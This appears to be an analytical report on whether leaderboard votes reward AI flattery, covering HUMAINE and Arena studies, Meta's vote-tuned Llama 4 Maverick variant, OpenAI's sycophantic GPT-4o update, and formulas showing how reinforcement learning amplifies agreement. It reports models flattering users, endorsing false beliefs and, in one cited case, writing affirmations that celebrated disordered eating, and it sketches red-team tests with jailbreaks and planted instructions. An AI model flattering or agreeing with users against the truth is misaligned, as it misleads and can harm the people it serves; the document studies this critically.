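A judge biased toward flattery would be a bigger problem than a noisy one. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to 100 opinionated questions so that they gushed over the user. People picked the flattering version about half the time, but chatbots acting as judges picked it about 75% to 85% of the time. A judge with that bias might also score flattering answers as more substantive, so some of flattery's effect would be attributed to substance. This probably didn't happen on a large scale in HUMAINE,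 where the flattery and substance scores are almost unrelated (correlation 0.04).

The result for people doesn't rule out a small reward for flattery. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, far too wide to detect a rise from 50% to 53%. The rewrites were also crude, and people may respond better to subtler praise.

### Agreement in older data and in the Arena's votes

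The idea that people's votes teach models to flatter predates HUMAINE. Its best-known evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness. The pairs came from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset. A regression on the 23 features predicted the preferred answer 71.3% of the time, about as well as a large preference model trained on the same data.

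Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of preference, though not always the best. No single feature shifted the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, or about 42 rating points. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the data "somewhat" encourage agreement with the user, a more modest claim than people often attribute to them.

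In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and had crowdworkers choose between an answer that corrected the user and a persuasive one that agreed. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and couldn't look anything up, so the experiment shows how often a persuasive answer fools people, not how much they like being agreed with.

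Agreement is also often correct, and the 2023 regression didn't separate deserved from undeserved agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) did, using an AI grader to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The researchers, most of them at Meta, applied the grader to HH-RLHF and to 12,759 Arena votes in which the user had made at least one claim.

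| How the preferred answer compared with the other (Arena) | More | Same | Less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the user | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Agreed when it should not have | 10.9% | 80.3% | 8.8% |
| Challenged the user when it should not have | 2.2% | 91.5% | 6.3% |

Voters favour agreeable answers, but the advantage shrinks from 8.6 percentage points to about 2 when only inappropriate agreement is counted. In HH-RLHF it shrinks from 10.6 points to 2.3. Much of the preference that Sharma and colleagues found was probably for models that confirm true statements. Voters also reasonably dislike models that wrongly correct them, and they dislike this more than they like undeserved agreement.

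The reward for flattery varies around the average, and seems to depend heavily on who is asking and whether they want to hear the truth. It was worryingly large when Arena users made invalid claims about morals or relationships. Voters then preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. When users made invalid claims but seemed open to correction, voters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

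These percentages come from pooled pairs with no adjustment for model strength, so they may be inflated like HUMAINE's 50 points. They also depend on the grader. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried three AI graders on the same answers, the share rated as inappropriately agreeing ranged from 31% to 42%, and the graders agreed with each other only moderately. But all three rated the preferred answers as more agreeable on average.

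Liu (2026) reached a different result from about 98,000 released Arena votes. Liu scored each answer on eleven simple text features, including length, formatting and sycophancy, and found that the sycophancy score had no significant effect (p = 0.72). Liu's conclusion that flattery doesn't predict Arena wins goes too far, because a simple score can miss flattery that isn't expressed in stock phrases, and voters may reward that flattery.

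The studies also measure different things. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, point out that researchers use "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with false claims, praising excessively or withholding criticism. People may like a sympathetic answer without wanting the model to accept everything they say. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice, and the preferred ones contained more emotional validation but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

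Tone is easier to measure than sycophancy, and it shows the same gap between pooled and adjusted figures. Arena classified the tone of answers in its own votes and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of 100 points. That figure doesn't adjust for which models wrote the answers. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) does, using English-language votes from 2024 and 2025. A positive tone added about 31 to 33 points in the simpler versions of Caoui's model, but only about 9 in the versions that let voters' tastes vary with the prompt. Caoui used broader tone categories than Arena, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the raw advantage of cheerful answers probably reflects which models wrote them rather than their tone.

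HUMAINE's 20 points are therefore plausible for the Arena too, though flattery could sway Arena visitors more or less than it sways HUMAINE's paid panellists. HUMAINE's longer conversations give models more chances to flatter, while Arena visitors bring their own questions and may care more about the answers.

### The ranking without surface appeal

To test whether flattery changes the order of the models, Prolific built a "taste board", a version of its leaderboard that removes the advantages from sycophancy, length and ungrounded confidence. The new ranking has a correlation of 0.99 with the ordinary one. Prolific concludes that the reward for flattery influences training but doesn't distort the ranking.

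A correlation of 0.99 leaves more room for movement than it seems to. If Prolific used the standard rank correlation, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the number of places a model moves and *n* is the number of models. With 51 models and ρ = 0.99, the squared moves add up to about 221, so a typical model moves about two places. That matters little across the whole board, but more at the top, where scores are close.

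The first four models keep their places, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from fifth to tenth. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Chat each climb three places, and the seventh-place model drops out of the top ten. Prolific warns that these shifts indicate which way a model moves, but not precisely how far. The shifts also combine the effects of three kinds of surface appeal, so flattery may account for only part of each.

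Prolific explains the high correlation by saying that the models that rely on flattery already rank near the bottom. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first in the earlier HUMAINE run, is an exception. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested it and 13 other models with about 3,300 messages designed to elicit undeserved agreement. When given no background on the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in about 48% of the time, the highest rate of the 14 models, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave in well under 1% of the time. A popular model can evidently be very sycophantic, although this doesn't show that sycophancy made it popular.

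Models moved noticeably when Arena controlled for formatting, length, emojis and tone together. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. These controls cover more than flattery, and an enthusiastic tone isn't necessarily flattering.

The distortion may also grow. Prolific estimates that the share of contests decided on surface appeal has risen from 6.6% towards 9%, because more models are now close in substance. Its claim about rankings is fair for the HUMAINE board as a whole, but too generous for the top of a crowded leaderboard, where a 20-point difference can move a model several places.

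### Hedged answers and reasoning models

Voters also penalize some habits that make a model more trustworthy. In HUMAINE, with model strength held fixed, the answer whose confidence better matched the evidence was slightly less likely to win (odds ratio 0.91, or about −16 points). Similarly, Caoui found that tentative answers on the Arena lost between 33 and 38 points compared with neutral ones. But assertive answers did no better than neutral ones, and in some versions of the statistical model they did worse.

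This matters for exploitability because hedges give users a chance to catch mistakes, and a developer who trains them away to please voters makes errors harder to notice. But many hedges are useless, and Caoui's tentative category includes any answer with enough qualifiers or disclaimers, whether or not the doubt was justified.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, also do worse in HUMAINE than their answers seem to deserve. The AI judge gives them top marks for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness, but Prolific places them in the bottom half of the preference ranking. It says they seem "careful and clinical" and are less engaging than their rivals. Engagement is one of the strongest predictors of preference in the data, with an odds ratio of 1.31, and most of its effect remains when the regression also adjusts for substance.

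The pattern can't hold for every reasoning model, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Caoui counts as one, is fifth in HUMAINE's ordinary ranking. In Caoui's Arena data, reasoning models are among the best liked. They are less popular only when compared with other models that have the same benchmark scores, which Caoui attributes to their slowness. HUMAINE participants also watch the answers appear and complain about slow ones, so impatience could explain part of reasoning models' low standing there too. Prolific does report that reasoning models tend to win by being less sycophantic than their opponents, so a model can succeed with these voters without flattering them.

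### The pull on training

Prolific warns that a company training on its pooled votes would optimize for a flattery bonus more than double its real size. That would be true of a reward model that only copied the pooled relationship between flattery and votes. But a real reward model takes the answers themselves as input, so it could learn what else made the stronger models' answers better and overestimate the bonus by less. Prolific didn't train a reward model to measure how much of the false bonus it would learn.

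Direct studies of reward models have had mixed results. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four, which favoured flattering rewrites about as often as people did, though often not on the same questions. Sharma and colleagues studied the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2, which was itself trained on both human and AI judgments. Two kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against this preference model: biased feedback on users' work and repetition of users' mistakes. But repetition of mistakes fell when the researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of several answers. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so votes can't be its only source. Even so, enough training on a small preference can produce a strong tendency.

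In HUMAINE, the correlation between a model's order of arrival and its sycophancy is about 0.01, so newer models aren't more sycophantic. They should be if the pull towards sycophancy were strong and developers didn't resist it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which had a language model rate chatbots for flattery and agreement, also found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy. On the Arena, however, the share of answers with a positive tone rose from 12% in Caoui's 2024 sample to 18% in the 2025 sample.

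The absence of a trend doesn't show that the incentive is harmless, because developers may be working against it. Prolific reports that one company moved its flagship from among the most sycophantic models to roughly neutral in one generation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are among the models that gain most when surface appeal is removed, so they apparently win without much flattery. At least some companies can resist the incentive without voters penalizing them severely.

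### Flattery is not yet exploitability

HUMAINE participants discussed subjects such as health, sport and cooking, and mostly wanted information. None of them attacked the models. The sycophancy score measures how much a model praises, and doesn't measure how readily it obeys.

The participants' ratings of trust, ethics and safety don't supply the missing evidence. In the earlier run, 65% of comparisons on these qualities were ties, against 10% for the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that open conversation rarely reveals these qualities, and recommend testing them with special scenarios.

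## The Llama 4 Maverick version built for the Arena

The studies of refusals and flattery compare models that differ in many ways. In April 2025, Meta unintentionally allowed a much closer comparison by putting one version of Llama 4 Maverick on the Arena and releasing another to the public.

### Second place and thirty-second place

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, with weights that anyone could download. The launch announcement advertised an Arena score of 1417, but that score belonged to an "experimental chat version", according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of Meta's documents. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who tried the released model soon noticed that it lacked the Arena version's expressive, emoji-filled style.

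In a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025) on 8 April, the Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Arena also released more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to add the public version and update its rules. A few days later the public version ranked 32nd. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it, most of which had been out for some time.

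Meta told The Verge that it tests many versions and that the entry was one optimized for chat. The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that the entry's full name, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, labeled it as experimental. But readers couldn't tell from the name that the score belonged to a model they couldn't download.

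Arena's April 2026 rules require a developer who wants a score listed before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can re-evaluate it. This would catch another mismatch like Maverick's, but a company can still tune a model for voters and release that same model to everyone.

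### Choosing among 27 variants

Meta had many versions to choose from. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled battles from the site between January and March 2025 and found 27 unnamed Meta models, plus another 16 on the Arena's image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete with Meta's on the leaderboard.

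Testing many variants and publishing the best one raises the expected score. If the variants' measured scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of 10 will on average score about 1.5σ above the mean, the best of 27 about 2σ, and the best of 50 about 2.2σ. The size of the gain therefore depends mostly on σ, and the two sides in this dispute used very different values:

| Estimate | Variants | Gain in points | Implied σ |
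| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singh and colleagues, summary of findings | 10 | about 100 | about 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | about 50 | about 27 |
| Arena's reply | 50 | about 11 | about 5 |

Singh and colleagues give two figures for what seems to be the same simulation, and the figures can't both be right. In its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the Arena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread arbitrarily and mixed up luck with real differences between variants. The Arena limits its own estimate to luck and argues that helping a developer find its best variant is part of a benchmark's job.

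Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real Arena. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, and two different variants of a larger one scored 1097 and 1059. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so the experiment can't show how much a company gains by choosing its highest-scoring version.

Unlike a lucky score, a variant's real appeal to voters lasts, so a company can select for flattery by choosing the top-scoring variant, even without training on any votes. The Arena has defended choosing variants by their appeal. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it wrote that if testing and data help models optimize for millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". In Maverick's case, it evidently objected to the lack of disclosure, not to tuning a model for votes.

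### Training on Arena data

Private testing also gives developers data. When Cohere went from one variant on the site to three, the share of Arena prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. To estimate how much such data help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o judging each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

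| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copy with the most Arena data more than doubled its win rate on ArenaHard, while its general knowledge stayed about the same. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes and doesn't represent the live site. That is a fair reason not to treat the result as an Arena score, although the researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings.

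The experiment also provides little evidence about agreeableness. The copies learned from example answers, not from which answer won, and they may have improved only because the training prompts resembled the test prompts. Singh and colleagues didn't measure whether the copies flattered more, refused less or gave in to attacks.

### How the two Mavericks differed

The best evidence on what Meta changed comes from Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, a toolkit for measuring the manner of a model's answers. They took the Arena version's answers from battles the Arena had released and gave the same prompts to the public version. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged which answer in each pair showed more of each of 40 traits, or marked the trait as not applicable.

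The toolkit combines these judgments into a number called strength, which is Cohen's kappa (κ) multiplied by relevance. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picks one answer over the other. Kappa measures how often those picks match the model of interest, beyond what chance would produce. With chance at one half, κ is twice the rate of agreement minus one. If the Arena version shows more of a trait in a share *m* of all pairs, and less of it in a share *l*, then

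strength = (2*m* / (*m* + *l*) − 1) × (*m* + *l*) = *m* − *l*

Strength is the share of pairs in which the Arena version shows more of the trait, minus the share in which it shows less. A strength of 0.97 for verbosity means the Arena version wrote the wordier answer in at least 97% of pairs.

The same calculation works for votes if the voter's choice replaces the model's identity. Findeis and colleagues applied it to 10,000 English-language Arena battles from June to August 2024. The last column below gives the share of votes that went to the answer with more of the trait, converted from their kappas. It counts only pairs in which the judge found a difference.

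| Trait | Arena version against public version | Strength in Arena votes | Share of votes won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More verbose | 0.97 | 0.16 | 58% |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 | 0.08 | 57% |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Engages more with the user | 0.95 | 0.01 | 51% |
| Compliments the user's question | 0.92 | 0.02 | 57% |
| Friendlier | 0.92 | 0.02 | 53% |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 | −0.07 | 17% |
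| Refuses to answer | −0.02 | −0.05 | 13% |
| Less harmful information | −0.02 | −0.02 | 34% |

The Arena version's answers were longer, warmer and more heavily formatted than the public version's in almost every pair. Most of these traits win votes, but several win very few, and engaging with the user makes almost no difference. The shares in the last column aren't adjusted for which models wrote the answers, so they are probably too high, like HUMAINE's pooled figures.

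Because the Arena version showed so many of these traits at once, the comparison can't show which of them won the votes. Length and formatting may have contributed much more than compliments. It is also unclear how strongly the Arena version tended to agree with people when they were wrong. Findeis and colleagues list the ten traits at each end of the scale, and agreement with false claims is in neither group, so its strength could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.83. They measured praise and warmth, but a model can show both without agreeing with false claims.

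The comparison is not quite controlled, because Meta hasn't disclosed how it made the Arena version. It may have trained the model differently or relied partly on a system prompt, a standing instruction that shapes every answer. The benchmark results in Meta's documents are for the released models, so they don't rule out a difference in ability between the two versions. Still, the versions probably differed far less in ability than most pairs of models on the leaderboard, and a fall of thirty places is hard to explain unless much of it came from differences in how they wrote their answers.

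Other developers haven't all followed Maverick's example. Findeis and colleagues compared how much successive models complimented users on 500 Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the baseline at zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked above Maverick, complimented users far more than GPT-4o did (0.55), but Google's next two models were about level with GPT-4o (−0.03 and 0.03). OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat scored 0.20, and OpenAI's next two models in the comparison scored −0.10 and zero.

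### What style control leaves in

The Arena already had a partial remedy in style control, which LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the leaderboard, introduced in August 2024. Style control adjusts scores for an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items by adding a term for each to the Bradley–Terry formula, as Prolific did for features such as flattery.

Suppose a model that uses a lot of bold text wins 55% of votes against an otherwise equal model that doesn't. Using bold this way in every battle adds about 35 points to its raw score, and style control removes them. If the same model also opens every answer with a compliment that adds 20 points, most of those points stay in its score because the formula has no term for compliments. Style control may still remove some of them if answers with compliments also tend to have more bold text.

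Style control moved the Arena version of Maverick from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The public version ranked 32nd, so length and formatting, at least as style control measures them, probably explain only part of the difference. Tone may explain some of the rest. In a post on sentiment published on 22 April, LMArena also adjusted for tone and emojis, and the Arena version fell.

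Adding more terms to the formula doesn't fully solve the problem, because some features are hard to separate from quality. A long answer may win because it looks impressive or because it contains more useful information, and the adjustment removes some of the credit in both cases. Style control is now the default for the text ranking, so a developer gains less from adding bold text and has more reason to work on features the formula doesn't cover.

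### Do voters check the facts?

Surge AI is harsher, saying that Arena voters skim for two seconds and choose whatever looks impressive, and that Maverick was the inevitable result. The company reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. That is plainly wrong, since the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

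Surge AI sells data labelling by trained people, so it benefits if AI developers distrust unpaid votes from the public. It also doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who judged them or how it treated ties. If it counted only votes that picked a winner, 52% disagreement would mean that voters matched its reviewers no more often than chance. That is hard to believe, given that Chiang and colleagues found good agreement between the crowd and experts.

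Findeis and colleagues' results also suggest that voters care about accuracy. When their AI judge considered one answer more factually correct, that answer won about two-thirds of the votes. But this is weak evidence, because the judge was poor at spotting the more correct answer. It agreed with two of the researchers only 64% of the time on a sample they labelled by hand.

Surge AI's examples show that a confident but wrong answer can win a vote, and the Arena's short conversations give voters little reason to check. The 52% figure is weak evidence until Surge AI publishes its method.

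### Refusals and harmful content

The Arena version refused only slightly less than the public version. Its strength for refusals was −0.02, meaning it refused less in slightly more pairs than it refused more. A drop of two percentage points in refusals corresponds to about 5 rating points, by the same arithmetic that gave 13 points for a change of 5%. Meta therefore seems to have made a far more popular model almost entirely by other means. This counts against the idea that a model must become much more compliant to rise on the leaderboard.

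The published strength of −0.02 for refusals doesn't show that the two versions were equally safe, because strength is always small for behaviour that rarely comes up. In the Arena's early data, a filter flagged about 3% of requests as unsafe. At that rate, 2,000 battles would include about 60 unsafe requests. If the public version refused 45 of them and the Arena version refused only 10, the Arena version would be much less safe, refusing 17% of unsafe requests instead of 75%. But the difference of 35 refusals, divided by 2,000 pairs, would give a strength of −0.0175, which rounds to −0.02.

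The same figure could also come from a harmless drop in technical refusals, which Findeis and colleagues' refusal trait doesn't separate from ethical ones.

The result for harmful content is even harder to interpret. Taken literally, −0.02 means the Arena version's answers were very slightly more harmful. But when Findeis and colleagues replaced the Gemini judge with Claude Haiku 4.5 in comparisons of other models, the strength of this trait changed by as much as 0.10, so a difference of 0.02 could easily come from the choice of judge.

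Both versions of Maverick could also have been unusually compliant compared with their rivals, and comparing the two with each other wouldn't reveal a weakness they share. Maverick fell five places in Movva and colleagues' safety-adjusted ranking, which would fit a model that seldom refuses.

The Maverick case is good evidence that voters reward a certain style of response, that this style can raise a model's ranking a lot, and that a major developer has tuned a model to please voters. It provides almost no evidence on whether the tuning made the model easier to exploit, because ordinary Arena prompts include few harmful requests or deliberate attacks.

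### Attacking both versions

No one appears to have published a red-team comparison of the two Mavericks. Outsiders can no longer use the Arena version and have only its answers from the released battles. Meta could run this comparison if it kept the model. The company already has a suitable method, Generative Offensive Agent Testing, in which a program simulates a moderately skilled attacker over several turns of conversation.

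The test should include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions planted in documents, and attempts to argue the model out of correct answers. Meta should report each result separately, since a model could easily get worse on one and not the others. It should also run the public and Arena versions with the same system prompt, to separate the effects of training and instructions. If attacks succeed 20% of the time against the public version and 25% against the Arena version, the testers would need about 1,100 attacks on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

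Outsiders could run a rougher test, because the public model's weights are available. They would fine-tune one copy on the Arena version's published answers, so that it picks up their style, and a second copy on the public version's answers to the same prompts. The second copy is needed because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards whatever the style of the examples. If attacks succeeded more often on the first copy, the likely cause would be what it learned from the Arena version's answers. If they succeeded equally often on both, the style itself would look harmless, but Meta's original tuning could still have weakened the Arena version in ways that its published answers don't reveal.

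## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and how training enlarges a small preference

Meta never explained how it made the Arena version of Maverick. OpenAI was more open about an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It released the update in late April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model flattered and agreed with people too much. OpenAI's two accounts describe what it changed in training and why its tests missed the problem.

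### What OpenAI changed

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains each new version of ChatGPT's model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their weights affect how the model behaves.

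The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

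OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it hasn't published an experiment that retrains the model without the new signal. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published a few days earlier, gives a simpler explanation, that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of training, so the April signal may have been a new use of familiar data. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the problem, but OpenAI hasn't shown how much.

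Besides praising people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of someone posing as a person with an eating disorder.

### Why the trials missed it

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy.

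OpenAI released the update because its numbers were good, even though a few testers were uneasy about it. It later called this decision "the wrong call". It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

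The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the results it examines in such tests. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings by agreeing with people would do well on these measures. A leaderboard is a weak check for the same reason when the developer has trained the model on similar votes.

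OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would block a launch over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B tests look good.

### Product feedback and leaderboard votes

OpenAI doesn't mention the Arena or any other leaderboard in its accounts of the update. Users also give a thumbs rating to one answer from a product they already know, whereas Arena voters compare two answers from anonymous models. The episode therefore doesn't show that trying to climb a leaderboard makes models sycophantic. It is still relevant to how training on people's approval affects models, because thumbs ratings and Arena votes are both quick reactions, usually from the person who asked the question.

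Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards agreement more strongly when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. A rater who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that confirms it, while an independent rater may not share the belief. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, Arena votes and thumbs ratings are riskier training data than the judgments of paid raters reading other people's prompts.

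Quick reactions can also differ from what people think later. Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found rare cases in which the chatbot undermined someone's ability to make decisions. The people affected rated those conversations positively at first, according to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*. OpenAI's remedy in April was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, a sensible goal but much harder to measure than a click.

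### When training makes a model agree more

Shapira and colleagues also work out mathematically when training on a reward makes a model more sycophantic. For any prompt, the starting model has some probability of giving each possible answer. Training raises the probability of answers with a high reward, but a penalty for drifting from the starting model stops it from always giving the highest-scoring one. In the ideal solution, each answer's original probability is multiplied by

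exp(*r*/β)

and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Here *r* is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty, so a smaller β means stronger training. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity, and in the HUMAINE formula it stood for the effect of a feature.)

Suppose the user's message implies a false belief, and let *A* be 1 if an answer endorses that belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

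change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(*A*, exp(*r*/β)) / *Z*

where *Z* is the average of exp(*r*/β). Both the average and the covariance are taken over the starting model's answers. Sycophancy grows on this prompt exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that answers endorsing the belief tend to get larger multipliers. If training is weak, the change is roughly Cov(*A*, *r*)/β, and its direction depends only on whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the others.

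For example, suppose the starting model endorses a user's mistake in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Suppose also that every agreeing answer has a reward 0.1 higher than every correction, which is what a reward model would learn if people preferred agreement 52.5% of the time. With β = 0.1, the multiplier for an agreeing answer is e (about 2.7) times the multiplier for a correction, so the share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to 40%.

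Training turns a slight preference into a large change by compounding it. Odds of 52.5 to 47.5 are about 1.1 to 1, and with β = 0.1 training raises that ratio to the tenth power. The effect also depends on how often the starting model agreed with the user. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the same training would raise the share to 2.7%, and if it never agreed, the share would stay at zero. A model that very probably gives the right answer whatever the user believes is therefore fairly safe from this effect.

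The formula also shows how OpenAI's explanation could be right even if the thumbs signal had a modest weight. Suppose agreeing answers score 0.05 lower than corrections on the primary signal and 0.10 higher on thumbs ratings. With weights of 80% on the primary signal and 20% on thumbs ratings, agreeing answers score 0.02 lower overall, and training makes the model less sycophantic. With weights of 60% and 40%, they score 0.01 higher, and training makes it more sycophantic. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its weights, but they show that changing the weights alone can reverse training's effect on sycophancy.

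### From people's choices to the reward

If the reward comes from comparisons between answers, the relevant comparisons are between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins each of these comparisons. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes people's preferences exactly, this average equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers. If the formula is only approximate, the average still has the same sign as the gap, as long as the average is large compared with the error.

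How often voters prefer agreement doesn't determine which way training will push a model, even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, so the learned reward is on average slightly higher for corrections.

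Stronger training can also reverse the effect on agreement. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the remaining 1% are superb and have a reward of 3. Training at β = 1 makes agreement more common. Stronger training, at β = 1/3, increases the share of superb corrections so much that agreement becomes rarer.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the correcting answers did on the rest.

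The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This fits the theory but is hardly surprising, since the reward scores were used both to group the prompts and to choose the answers. A stronger sign of amplification is that, across all the prompts, a model they tested after full reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its counterpart without it.

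The exact results assume unlimited comparison data, a reward model that can represent any pattern of preferences, and training that reaches the ideal solution. Real training meets none of these conditions. The 30% to 40% figure also relies on answers from a model that the researchers instructed to agree or disagree, and these may differ from the answers a starting model would give without that instruction.

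### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt is

λ = max(0, β × ln(*m*₁/*m*₀))

where *m*₁ is the average of exp(*r*/β) among agreeing answers and *m*₀ is its average among the others. In the example above the penalty is 0.1, which cancels the reward for agreeing and returns the share to 20%. Of all the trained models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, this one stays closest to what training would have produced without the penalty. It should therefore preserve most of the other benefits of training.

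The penalty removes only the sycophancy that training adds, so a model that was already sycophantic stays that way. A developer would also need a reliable way to detect false beliefs and answers that endorse them. Endorsement can be subtle, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar agreement score when choosing among several answers.

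### How far a small reward could move flattery

The same reweighting gives a rough idea of what HUMAINE's reward for flattery could do in training. Let *t* be how flattering an answer is, in standard deviations from the starting model's average, and suppose it follows a bell curve. Suppose also that the reward rises in a straight line with slope *s*. Multiplying the bell curve by the training weight gives

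exp(−*t*²/2) × exp(*st*/β) ∝ exp(−(*t* − *s*/β)²/2)

This is the same bell curve with its centre moved by *s*/β. If a reward model learns the voters' preference exactly, the slope *s* is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. HUMAINE's odds ratio of 1.12, with model strength held fixed, gives an *s* of 0.113, and its pooled ratio of 1.33 gives 0.285.

| β | Shift at an odds ratio of 1.12 | Shift at an odds ratio of 1.33 |
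| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 standard deviations | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

With β = 0.1, the smaller reward makes the average answer more flattering than about 87% of the starting model's answers, and the larger reward makes it more flattering than about 99.8%.

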